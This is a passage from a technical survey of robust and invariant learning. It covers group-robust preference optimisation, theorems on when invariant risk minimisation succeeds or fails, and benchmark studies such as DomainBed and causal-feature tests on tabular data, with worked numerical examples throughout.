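$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

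Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of an answer under the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ its probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. Minimising the average loss favours the group that supplied the most judgements. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) replaces the average with the largest loss over the groups. It also adds the group to the model's input, whereas Sagawa and colleagues assume that the model never sees the group. The model can therefore give different answers to groups with different preferences.

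The paper proves convergence for certain losses. It reports better results for the worst-off groups and smaller differences between groups than with non-robust training, on synthetic data, real data and publicly available language models. It covers the worst case for a known group whose preferences the majority would otherwise outweigh. The uncertainty set does not include groups that supplied no judgements or prompts designed to make the model misbehave.

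Noise is a problem here too. Before training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the loss is $\log 2$ on every pair of answers. If one group's raters split evenly on every pair, no model can get that group's average loss below $\log 2$. The untrained model therefore already minimises the worst-group loss, even if another group's raters agree on everything and would benefit from training. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would remove the problem, but that requires estimating how much the raters in each group disagree with one another.

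## 2020 to 2024: theorems on when invariant risk minimisation works

Unlike group DRO, IRM needs only domain labels, but its 2019 guarantee covers only linear models. Later theorems show how far that guarantee extends and why IRM fails beyond it. The failures come from too few domains, the penalty in IRMv1, or the invariance principle itself.

### More domains than domain-dependent features

Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski gave the first analysis of IRM for classification in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and comes with two hidden sets of features:

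$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2I).$$

In Rosenfeld and colleagues' setup, the invariant features $z_c$ relate to the label in the same way in every domain, while the mean and variance of the features $z_e$ depend on the domain $e$. The model receives only $x=f(z_c,z_e)$, which combines the two sets of features but in principle allows both to be recovered. The setup assumes unlimited data from each domain, so sampling noise can't explain any failure. The goal is the optimal invariant predictor, which makes the best possible use of $z_c$ and ignores $z_e$.

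Let $f$ and the representation be linear, and let $z_e$ have $d_e$ dimensions. If there are more than $d_e$ training domains, every non-trivial solution that meets IRM's constraint ignores $z_e$, except in degenerate cases. If there are $d_e$ domains or fewer and the means are linearly independent, some solution that uses $z_e$ also meets the constraint and has a lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor, so IRM's solution relies on features that can change.

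Suppose, for example, that two domain-dependent features each have variance 1. For the label $+1$, their means are 2 and 1 in the first training domain, and 1 and 2 in the second. The best weight on a feature with mean $m$ and variance $v$ is $2m/v$. The first feature alone fails the test because its best weight is 4 in the first domain and 2 in the second. But the sum of the two features has mean 3 and variance 2 in both domains, so its best weight is 3 in both and it passes.

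If the only invariant feature has mean 1 and variance 1 and the labels are balanced, a rule based on it alone is right 84% of the time. Adding the sum of the two non-invariant features raises this to 99% in both training domains. In a new domain where those two features have means $-2$ and $-1$, the combined rule is right 7% of the time. A third training domain would have ruled out the sum if the means there were 2 and 3, which add up to 5, but not if they were 3 and 0, which add up to 3 as in the first two domains.

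In this example, the sum alone predicts the label correctly 98% of the time in training, so a rule that uses no invariant features beats the invariant one. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the domain-dependent features predict the label well enough.

Their threshold is simpler than the one in the 2019 theorem and slightly easier to meet. They also prove what happens when there are too few domains to meet it. They expect complex data to have far more domain-dependent features than training domains. A user with a folder of photographs can't count these hidden features, so can't check whether there are enough domains.

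### Invariant near the training data only

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training but behaves like ERM elsewhere. As an illustration, suppose there is one domain-dependent feature $z$, the colour of the scene, which ranges from sandy (negative) to green (positive). The mean of $z$ is 2 for cows and $-2$ for camels in the first training domain, and 3 and $-3$ in the second, with variance 1 in each case.

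The predictor uses only the animal's shape when $z$ lies between $-6$ and $6$. For the roughly 7 in 10,000 training pictures outside that interval, it uses ERM's rule, which combines shape and colour. In those pictures, colour identifies the animal almost perfectly, so the predictor has a lower loss than the truly invariant rule. Its IRM penalty is practically zero, so its penalised objective is also lower at any realistic penalty weight.

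Suppose a test domain has cows around $-10$ and camels around $10$. Nearly all its pictures lie outside the interval, where the predictor classifies by colour and gets almost all of them wrong.

The general construction replaces the interval with balls around the training means, where a number $\varepsilon>1$ sets the radius. The share of training data outside the balls is at most

$$p=\exp\!\big(-d_e\min(\varepsilon-1,(\varepsilon-1)^2)/8\big).$$

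With 1,000 domain-dependent features and $\varepsilon=1.5$, $p$ is about $3\times10^{-14}$, so no realistic dataset would contain such an example. The penalty shrinks in proportion to $p^2$.

This proves only that such a predictor exists, and training might not find it. The result also applies only to test domains far from the training data. If a new domain swapped the colours, with cows around $-2$ and camels around $2$, its pictures would lie inside the interval and the predictor would classify them by shape. Colored MNIST is a swap of this kind, because the same red and green appear in training and test.

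Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM fundamentally doesn't improve on ERM in the nonlinear setting. Their construction supports this conclusion for feature values absent from training, but not for values seen in training whose relation to the label later reverses. A better penalty wouldn't help much, because even the exact constraint allows a predictor that is invariant on all the training data and arbitrary everywhere else. The training domains would have to cover the feature values that may occur later.

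### A penalty that accepts too much

Kamath and colleagues found a failure caused by the penalty. They used their two-number version of Colored MNIST again, but this time the digit disagrees with the label in only 10% of cases. Colour disagrees with the label in 20% of cases in one training domain, 25% in the other and 90% at test.

Let $a$ be the size of the prediction when digit and colour agree and $b$ its size when they disagree, with the sign of the digit in both cases. Under squared error, the scalar test behind IRMv1 requires $\mathbb E[\varphi(\varphi-Y)]=0$ for the prediction $\varphi$. If colour disagrees with the label at a rate $\beta$, this becomes

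$$a^2(0.9-0.8\beta)+b^2(0.1+0.8\beta)=a(0.9-\beta)+b(\beta-0.1).$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so a rule that passes in two domains passes in all of them. Subtracting one domain's equation from the other's leaves

$$(a-b)\big(0.8(a+b)-1\big)=0.$$

If $a=b$, both are 0, which always predicts zero, or both are 0.8, which is the digit rule. If $a+b=1.25$, the values are 0.956 and 0.294 in either order, and these rules use colour. They violate the full IRM constraint because the average label for each prediction changes from domain to domain, but they pass the scalar test because rescaling their predictions wouldn't lower the loss.

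The table gives the predictions and the loss, which is half the squared error.

| Rule | Prediction if digit and colour agree | Prediction if they disagree | Loss at 20% | Loss at 25% | Loss at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, limit of a large penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

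Raising the penalty weight moves IRMv1 from the ERM rule towards one that depends more on colour. Adding training domains doesn't help as long as colour disagrees with the label in fewer than 28% of cases in each. This harms only the confidence of the predictions, not their accuracy, because ERM, IRM and IRMv1 all choose the label that the digit suggests.

The original Colored MNIST doesn't have this problem because, with 25% label noise, the only real solutions to the same calculation are the digit rule and zero. The extra solutions appear only when the digit disagrees with the label in less than about 15% of cases. Success on the original dataset is therefore weak evidence that the penalty can replace the constraint elsewhere.

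When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with the new rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, so the failure was milder than the calculation predicts. The failure became clearer with a network that processed the digit and the colour separately.

They also show why a user can't simply enforce the condition exactly. With 25% label noise and colour disagreement of 10%, 20% and 30% in three domains, the scalar test finds the digit rule. When they shifted these rates by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might, only the rule that always predicts zero still passed. A moderate penalty weight tolerates such differences, so the right weight depends on the amount of data as well as the problem.

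### Two invariant rules with different worst cases

Even the full constraint, with unlimited data, can lead to the wrong rule. Kamath and colleagues construct a set of domains with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that each take the values $-1$, 0 and 1. In every domain, the expected label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone. Both single-feature rules are therefore invariant, and no rule that uses both features is.

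The first feature is zero in a third of cases. The second is zero in a share $\tfrac13+2\theta$ of cases, where $\theta$ varies between domains from $-\tfrac16$ to $\tfrac13$. A zero carries no information about the label, so the first rule's loss is 0.47 in every domain, while the second rule's is $0.47+0.09\theta$. If $\theta$ is negative in all training domains, IRM picks the second rule. But the first rule is the minimax choice, because the second rule's loss approaches 0.50, the same as always predicting zero, as $\theta$ approaches $\tfrac13$.

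This failure comes from the IRM principle itself. IRM minimises average training loss among invariant rules. Invariance requires the target to depend on a feature in the same way in every domain, but the feature can still be informative more often in some domains than in others. Requiring equal loss in every domain would solve this case, but it would also exclude useful rules whenever some domains are harder than others.

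*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) describes a less harmful ambiguity. If a set of variables contains all the direct causes of the target, it stays invariant when we add variables that are not effects of the target. The direct causes are therefore the smallest invariant set but not the only one. The added variables don't change the best prediction, because they reveal nothing about the target beyond what the direct causes already do, but they matter to someone trying to identify causes.

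### When IRM and ERM learn the same thing

Using IRM makes sense only if ERM would learn something worse from the same data. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared the two in terms of how many examples each needs. They first consider covariate shift, where the inputs change between domains but the expected target given the whole input doesn't. ERM and IRM then have the same ideal solution. To get within $\nu$ of the lowest possible risk with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

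$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}\ \text{ examples for ERM and }\ \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal H|}{\delta}\ \text{ for IRM.}$$

Here $L$ is the largest possible loss and $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of candidate models, which must be large for the IRM formula to hold. With a million models, $L=1$, $\nu=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the two formulas give about 14,000 and 14,560. Both are upper bounds on what the methods need, so their similarity is only weak evidence that neither method has an advantage.

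ERM and IRM differ when a hidden variable affects both the target and a feature, or when a feature is an effect of the target. In both cases, ERM keeps using the spurious feature however much data it has. For linear and polynomial models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM's coefficients come within $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the right ones given a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the distance takes up to 16 times as much data. They later corrected an error in the proof, but the main findings did not change. The number of domains must also grow with the number of inputs raised to the degree of the polynomial, so 100 inputs and a quadratic relation require something like 10,000 domains.

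Their experiments on variants of Colored MNIST fit this division. In one variant, they left the labels unflipped and made colour predictive by keeping mostly pictures whose colour matched the label. ERM and IRM did about equally well on this variant. In another, a hidden variable linked colour and label. ERM's test error was about 70%, and IRM's was about 45%, only slightly better than guessing.

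### When the label leaves no room for doubt

The variant with unflipped labels resembles ordinary photo datasets more closely than the original does, because people usually label an animal by looking at it and ignore the background. In theory both methods should learn the digit in this variant, but in practice both fail. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, attribute the failure to invariant features that are fully informative, meaning that the rest of the input adds no information about the label.

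In one example, an invariant feature is 0 or 1 and always equals the label, while a spurious feature, also 0 or 1, usually agrees with it. A rule that predicts 1 when the invariant feature plus half the spurious one is at least 0.75 is right for all four combinations of values. It makes no errors in any domain, so no other final rule can beat it. With a loss that counts errors, it meets IRM's constraint however many domains there are. But if the spurious feature later takes the value 3, the rule predicts 1 regardless of the invariant feature.

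Ahuja and colleagues prove that if the test domains contain only combinations of features that occurred in training, both ERM and IRM succeed in this setting, even if they use spurious features. If the spurious features take new values, both fail. If the invariant features can take new values too, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success. The training data can't identify the true boundary because many boundaries fit through the gap between the two classes, and later examples may fall between these boundaries. In linear regression, by contrast, a limited range of values can determine a straight line.

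The proposed remedy for new spurious values is the information bottleneck, which selects the predictor that retains the least information about the input while still predicting well. If the two features agree 90% of the time, together they carry about 1.47 bits of information. The invariant feature alone carries 1 bit and still predicts perfectly, so the bottleneck selects the predictor that uses only this feature. The practical version adds a penalty on the variance of the model's output to the IRMv1 objective.

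The bottleneck can't replace invariance. Suppose the label depends on two invariant features and some noise, and a spurious feature copies the label with fewer errors than the noise causes. The copy carries 1 bit and predicts better than the two invariant features, which carry 2 bits, so the bottleneck alone would select the copy. Only a comparison between domains reveals that the copy's accuracy varies. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the data, combining IRM with the bottleneck works both in this kind of problem and when the invariant features are fully informative, while each method alone works in only one of the two cases.

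Their tests on small linear problems only partly support this. The first row gives squared error, and the others give error rates. For comparison, a model trained without spurious correlations reached a squared error of 10.4.

| Problem | Domains | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, partly informative features | 3 | 13.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
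| Classification, fully informative features | 3 | 42% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Classification, fully informative features | 6 | 37% | 46% | 2% | 43% |

With six domains, the combined method did little better than IRM alone, even though the bottleneck alone solved the problem. The theorem describes the exact optimum, which training with two competing penalties evidently doesn't always reach.

### Conditions under which IRM is minimax

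IRM also has a positive result for nonlinear models. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, split the input into $X_1$ and $X_2$ and consider every domain in which the target has the same distribution given $X_1$. They prove that the solution of the full two-level problem minimises the worst-case risk over all these domains under four conditions:

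- Every representation that is invariant across the training domains is also invariant across all domains.
- The training domains between them cover all possible values of $X_1$.
- The representation has more dimensions than $X_1$.
- The distribution of the target given $X_1$ has a continuous density. For classification, the condition is instead that at least two labels remain possible for every value of $X_1$.

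The main step is to show that a representation invariant across all domains can't depend on $X_2$. Suppose one does, and it distinguishes a red digit from a green one of the same shape. The set of domains includes one where a digit of that shape is red exactly when its label is 1, and another where it is green exactly when its label is 1. A red digit of that shape then has label 1 in the first domain and label 0 in the second, so the representation isn't invariant. IRM can therefore use only functions of $X_1$, and the best of these is also the minimax rule, by the argument Rojas-Carulla and colleagues gave for causal prediction.

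These conditions exclude the failures above. Kamath and colleagues' second invariant rule can't arise, because the set contains domains that break the relation between $X_2$ and the target. The coverage condition rules out new values of the invariant features, and the condition on labels rules out cases where those features fully determine the label.

The theorem depends mostly on its first condition, which Toyota and Fukumizu note doesn't hold in general. They know of no sufficient conditions for it in their setting. Kamath and colleagues give a partial answer for families of domains governed by a parameter, with finitely many inputs and labels. If the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameter (roughly, functions whose behaviour in one small region determines them everywhere), almost any two domains are enough for full IRM, but if they are only continuous, even infinitely many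 training domains may not be enough. Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem also assumes that someone can solve the full IRM problem, and it doesn't cover IRMv1.

### Pretrained features and the path of training

These theorems mostly describe the best solutions within a broad class of models, such as all linear or all continuous functions. Developers often start from a network pretrained on other data, which changes what training is likely to find. Pretraining could help, since 11 suitable domains would be enough if the frozen network retained only ten domain-dependent features and Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear model described them well. It could also hurt if the network has merged animal and background into one feature, as may have happened with the skin lesions and coloured patches.

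The theorems also mostly leave open which of many good solutions gradient descent reaches, and how quickly. Ahuja and colleagues analyse this for their example with two binary features. Gradient descent on the ordinary average loss eventually drops the spurious feature there, but very slowly. When the features agree 90% of the time on average, training with the bottleneck penalty reduces the spurious feature's weight to a thousandth of the invariant feature's. In the same time, ordinary training leaves it at 9% or more of the invariant feature's weight.

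## 2020 to 2026: tests of both approaches on benchmark data

The theorems describe data on which IRM works and data on which it fails, but a developer usually can't tell which kind they have. In most large comparisons on existing datasets, ERM does about as well as IRM and group DRO, or better. Researchers disagree about whether the methods or the datasets explain this result.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on the IRM paper, compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). Two of the datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, consist of altered handwritten digits. The other five contain natural variation, such as differences between wildlife pictures from different camera sites, or between photographs and cartoons of the same kinds of object.

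Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's software, DomainBed, trains on all domains but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every domain. Each algorithm is tuned by trying 20 random combinations of settings per left-out domain. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. Group DRO used the domains as its groups.

The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

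| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Group DRO, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | Group DRO, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Each training domain in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 | 32.2 |
| Pictures from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 | 61.2 |

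No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. Most of ERM's lead in the first row comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where ERM reached 41.2% and IRM 35.7%. Over the other six datasets, ERM averages 71.3%, IRM 71.1% and group DRO 70.9%. IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM 69.0%.

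This pattern is roughly what the theory predicts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes how the pictures look but probably not which label is right for a given picture. Ahuja and colleagues had shown that when this holds, ERM and IRM have the same ideal solution. IRM therefore had little to gain on six of the seven datasets.

ERM's results also depended partly on human judgement. For all but the digit datasets, training included random crops, mirror images, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think of such alterations as removing features. Someone who randomly changes the colours of the training pictures has decided that colour shouldn't matter, much as the designer of an uncertainty set decides what may vary. With these alterations, a larger network and careful tuning, ERM beat the best published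 results on four datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Some earlier gains over ERM may therefore have reflected a weak baseline, although the rival methods might also improve with the same changes.

### Choosing settings without test data

On Colored MNIST, the choice of tuning data matters more than the algorithm. The three methods are within 0.2 points of each other when settings are chosen on held-out images from the training domains, and up to 4.1 points apart when each training domain is held out in turn. In both cases, all three are far below the 75% that a rule based on the digit would reach. IRM leads ERM by almost 12 points when settings are chosen on the test domain.

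Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. In ordinary supervised learning, developers choose settings using held-out data that resemble the test data, but no such data exist when the test domain is unseen. Any substitute requires an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains. Holding out pictures from the training domains assumes that the test domain is similar to them, while holding out whole domains assumes that all domains, including the test domain, come from a common source. IRM assumes neither, so tuning it by either rule may discard the models it is designed to find.

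Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed tuning on the test domain only as a diagnostic. They limited it to 20 evaluations on that domain and did not allow early stopping.

A method's own assumption can also provide the rule for selecting a model. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) trains models to satisfy independence conditions derived from a causal diagram, then selects the model that satisfies them best. This worked better than selecting by validation accuracy. The method's average accuracy across domains was only competitive with the baselines', but its worst-domain accuracy was higher than that of any baseline. DomainBed's main results are averages, which can hide better worst-domain accuracy.

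### When the test groups are known

Worst-case training has done better where the groups used in training are also the groups that matter at test time. One example is CivilComments, a collection of online comments that is also part of *WILDS*. In the earlier comparison of methods for labelled groups, group DRO clearly beat ERM on this dataset's worst group, although sampling groups equally did at least as well.

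The algorithm is the same as in DomainBed, but the groups contain different information. A group of toxic comments that mention a particular religion isolates examples that a model is likely to misclassify, unlike a group of all the cartoons in a collection. A worst-case guarantee over photographs, paintings and cartoons also does not cover sketches.

### Causal features in data about people

Tables of data about people, unlike photographs, list features that can be sorted into causes and effects. Nastl and Hardt (2024) used such tables in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* to test the idea behind invariant prediction without relying on any particular algorithm. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each naturally divided into domains.

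They sorted the features using published research and, for some tasks, medical advice. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider set, "arguably causal", added features that plausibly affect the target and features that may both affect it and be affected by it. In predicting diabetes, education and past smoking are causal. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure is anti-causal, meaning diabetes affects it.

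In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domains, allowing for the margin of error. Models using the wider causal set came next, and those using the strict causal set came last. The causal models also did not lose less accuracy in the new domain. Models with all features lost significantly less than those with the strict causal set in 7 tasks, and practically the same amount as those with the wider set in 15. In all five tasks whose data contained anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain.

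The strict sets are often tiny. Two hospital tasks have 7,491 features, of which Nastl and Hardt classed 5 as causal. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models trained on the strict set mostly predicted the most common label. Their poor accuracy therefore reflects how little information they had, as well as how well that information carried over to new domains. The wider set, with 1,445 features in those two hospital tasks, is a fairer test, but models trained on it weren't the most accurate either.

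IRM and four other invariant or causal methods could run on the eight tasks with at least two sufficiently large training domains. None improved on ordinary models trained on the wider causal set. Nastl and Hardt chose settings by accuracy within the training domains, so the doubts about tuning apply here too. Invariant causal prediction returned a non-empty set of causes in only one of six tasks.

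They stress that their findings do not contradict the theory, in which the causal rule is the minimax choice against arbitrarily large interventions on the features. Their test domains contain only the changes that occurred between, say, one group of patients and another. In their simulations, causal features performed better only after a strong shift.

They also doubt that the target's mechanism stays fixed in such data. Smaller classes seem to have improved teaching in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. If a cause has different effects in different places, the causal rule loses its guarantee, as do all the other rules.

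### Wrong labels or mild shifts?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked more closely at three tasks in which the causal models had done especially badly. Several features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the target changed most between domains. For many features not labelled causal, that relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues infer that the labels are wrong or that unmeasured variables interfere. The second explanation could hold even if the labels were correct, because the theory guarantees stability only when the model includes all the direct causes, and surveys rarely record them all.

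Nastl and Hardt had anticipated part of this objection. They moved single features in and out of the causal sets, and also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. No subset clearly beat the full set except in one task, predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. Models did better on that task when they weren't given the skill the question tested as a feature, though it is one of the clearest causes in the study. The random search is convincing for a task with 7 features, which have only 128 subsets, but it can't rule out a better subset for the income task, whose 23 features have more than 8 million.

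Mild shifts seem the stronger objection. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate it with simulated data in which

$$y=ax+s\,b^\top r+\text{noise}.$$

Here $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ contains the others, and $s$ is 1 in training. If $s$ stays at 1, the model with all features wins at test, and if $s$ becomes $-1$, the model with only $x$ wins. We can also work out where the advantage changes hands. Suppose that the noise has variance 1, that $r$ is independent of $x$ and averages zero, and that $b^\top r$ has variance $v$. The squared error at test is

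$$1+(1-s)^2v\ \text{ with all features},\qquad 1+s^2v\ \text{ with } x \text{ alone}.$$

The model with all features is better whenever $s$ exceeds one half. A feature that loses 40% of its strength in the new domain is therefore still worth using. (As an account of causes the equation is odd, since it makes $r$ an input to $y$. But the calculation needs only the change in the relation.)

### Benchmarks that can't show a benefit

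In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) extend this objection to most of the field's benchmarks. On many of them, a model's accuracy in the test domain rises roughly linearly with its accuracy in the training domains, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen and colleagues argue that this pattern shows the benchmarks contain no harmful change in spurious features. Many researchers had taken it as a sign that such features do little harm in practice.

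In the invented cow photographs, shape gives the right label for 82% of the training pictures and background for 85%. As models classify a growing share of pictures by background instead of shape, their training accuracy rises from 82% to 85%. If background is right for 84% of the test pictures, test accuracy also rises, from 82% to 84%, and plotting it against training accuracy gives a rising line. On the coast, where background is right for 10%, test accuracy falls from 82% to 10% as training accuracy rises. A method that ignores the background therefore scores higher than one that relies on it only in the coastal test.

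*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* proposes a test for whether a benchmark is suitable. Researchers train many models and reject the benchmark if accuracy inside the training domains has a strong positive correlation with accuracy outside them. The test is based on necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. When these conditions hold, the correlation disappears, so a benchmark that still shows it must violate them. A benchmark without the correlation may still be unsuitable for other reasons. The paper's audit found the correlation in most leading datasets. For future benchmarks, the paper recommends looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic.

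A rising line can also appear when relying on spurious features lowers accuracy on some of the test data. Suppose 70% of a test set is easy. A model that is right on 95% of the easy part and 40% of the rest averages 78.5%, while one that is right on 85% and 55% averages 76%. The first model has the higher average despite being 15 points worse on the hard part. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks and found coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of the standard test set, in which higher accuracy in training predicted lower accuracy at test. Because they searched specifically for this pattern, their results show that such failures exist, but not how often a user would meet them.

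A dataset chosen because spurious features fail on it can show whether a method removes them, but not whether a developer should expect such failures. If most real changes resemble those in the existing benchmarks, ERM is a sensible default for most uses. Salaudeen's reply, in *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), is that some critical uses need more protection. He objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. This is a minimax argument, and it depends on how bad a failure would be as well as how likely it is.

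### Cases where a benefit appeared

DomainBed and the tabular study found no benefit in their data, though neither pair of researchers claims that one is impossible. Other studies have found a benefit where a relation between features no longer held. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues predicted the activity of genes from that of other genes, and chose problems in which an experiment had disturbed a gene that was strongly correlated with the target gene but had no effect on it. Predictions from an invariant subset of genes then had less severe errors than those from a regression on the pooled data. Because the problems were selected to be difficult, the result provides little evidence about typical ones.

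*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives an example in which the correlations among the features change. A model constrained to follow the causal structure had higher error on data like the training data but lower error on the changed data. Nastl and Hardt name two medical tasks as candidates for future tests: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical record system.

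### Newer variants of invariant learning

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, accept that variants of IRM often fail to beat well-tuned ERM, and attribute this to the penalty. They prove that if the training risks add up to at most $\delta$, the squared derivative that IRMv1 penalises is at most $2L\delta$ in every training domain, where $L$ limits how fast the derivative can change. With $L=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the penalty can't exceed 0.02 in any domain. A large network that fits its training data closely therefore has a penalty near zero, whatever features it uses.

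To fix this, they square the derivative for each example before averaging, then combine the domains with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative. With two domains and a lowest allowed weight of $-1$, the combined penalty is twice the larger penalty minus the smaller. Penalties of 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.8, the penalty of a hypothetical domain more extreme than either.

A drawback of the new penalty is that it isn't zero for an invariant rule when the labels are noisy. In the two-number version of Colored MNIST with 25% label noise, the penalty under squared error is 0.75 for the correct digit rule and 0 for a model that always predicts zero. Yoshida and Slavakis report consistent gains over other IRM variants on simulated data and four image datasets. Those variants often perform worse than ERM, so the gains alone don't show that the new method beats ERM.

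*Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different weakness, which appears when the invariant features differ in frequency between domains. Suppose that smoking affects a diagnosis in the same way in two hospitals, but that the diagnosis is harder to predict for smokers, with a loss of 0.6 against 0.2 for other patients. If half the patients smoke in one hospital and a quarter in the other, the correct rule has an average loss of 0.4 in the first and 0.3 in the second. A method that requires equal loss in both hospitals would rule it out. The correct rule does satisfy IRM's condition, but Wong and colleagues find that IRM performs poorly under such shifts when data are limited.

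Wong and colleagues weight each patient by how common that type of patient is in the other hospital. The weighted loss of the correct rule is then 0.15 in both hospitals. In practice, the method has to learn simultaneously which features are invariant and how common their values are. They report better results than widely used baselines on Colored MNIST and DomainBed datasets with this kind of shift.

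*Understanding Domain Generalization* proves that several algorithms can learn invariant features from data with noisy labels, where ERM tends to rely on spurious features. Its experiments on simulated and real data with added label noise gave no clear evidence that this theoretical advantage improves performance in general.

### Pretrained networks and language models

Pretraining makes all these comparisons harder to interpret. DomainBed's experiments on natural images start from a network already trained on other images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task doesn't say how developers may use such networks, and warns about leaks of information from the test domain. If the earlier training included cartoons, then cartoons aren't an unseen domain, and ERM's success would partly reflect the breadth of the earlier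 data. A developer may be happy with that success, but it is little evidence of how ERM would perform on domains that the earlier data missed.

Researchers can look for causal features inside a language model. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer will be correct. Many internal features predict this well on familiar inputs, but very few still do on unfamiliar ones, and those few are the ones that have a causal effect on the answer. Methods based on causal features significantly outperformed the others on unfamiliar inputs, and one of them came first on 8 of 10 such tasks.

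"Causal" is used more narrowly here, to mean that the features cause the model's output, not the facts it describes. This kind of causation is easier to check, because an experimenter can change a language model's internal activity and see whether the answer changes. Nastl and Hardt had to rely on published research to argue that education affects diabetes.

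## 2018 to 2026: training when no domains are labelled

Many datasets come without the group labels that group DRO needs or the domain labels that IRM needs. A company may not ask its users about their background, and people who collect pictures from the web rarely know the conditions under which each was taken. A developer without these labels can still look at which examples a model gets wrong.

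### High loss as a sign of a neglected group

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues considered speech recognisers that work badly for people with a minority accent. Some of these speakers stop using the product, so the next version has even fewer of their recordings to learn from and serves them worse still.

Suppose the company doesn't know which group each user belongs to, but assumes that every group makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of its users. Each group's distribution then gives any example at most $1/\alpha$ times its weight in the pooled distribution $P$, which limits how far the group's distribution can be from $P$. A large enough ball around $P$ therefore contains every group's distribution, so the worst-case risk over the ball is an upper bound on each group's risk. Training to reduce the worst-case risk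 lowers this bound without using group labels.

Hashimoto and colleagues measure distance by the chi-squared divergence, the average of $(Q/P-1)^2$ under $P$, and use a radius of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$. For a group of 10% that is 81. (A radius of $1/\alpha-1$, here 9, would also be enough, because the average of $(Q/P)^2$ is at most $1/\alpha$.) In practice they pick a threshold $\eta$ and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\ell-\eta,0)^2\big].$$

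Examples with a loss below $\eta$ have no effect, and squaring gives the worst examples more influence than they have in the average over the worst fraction.

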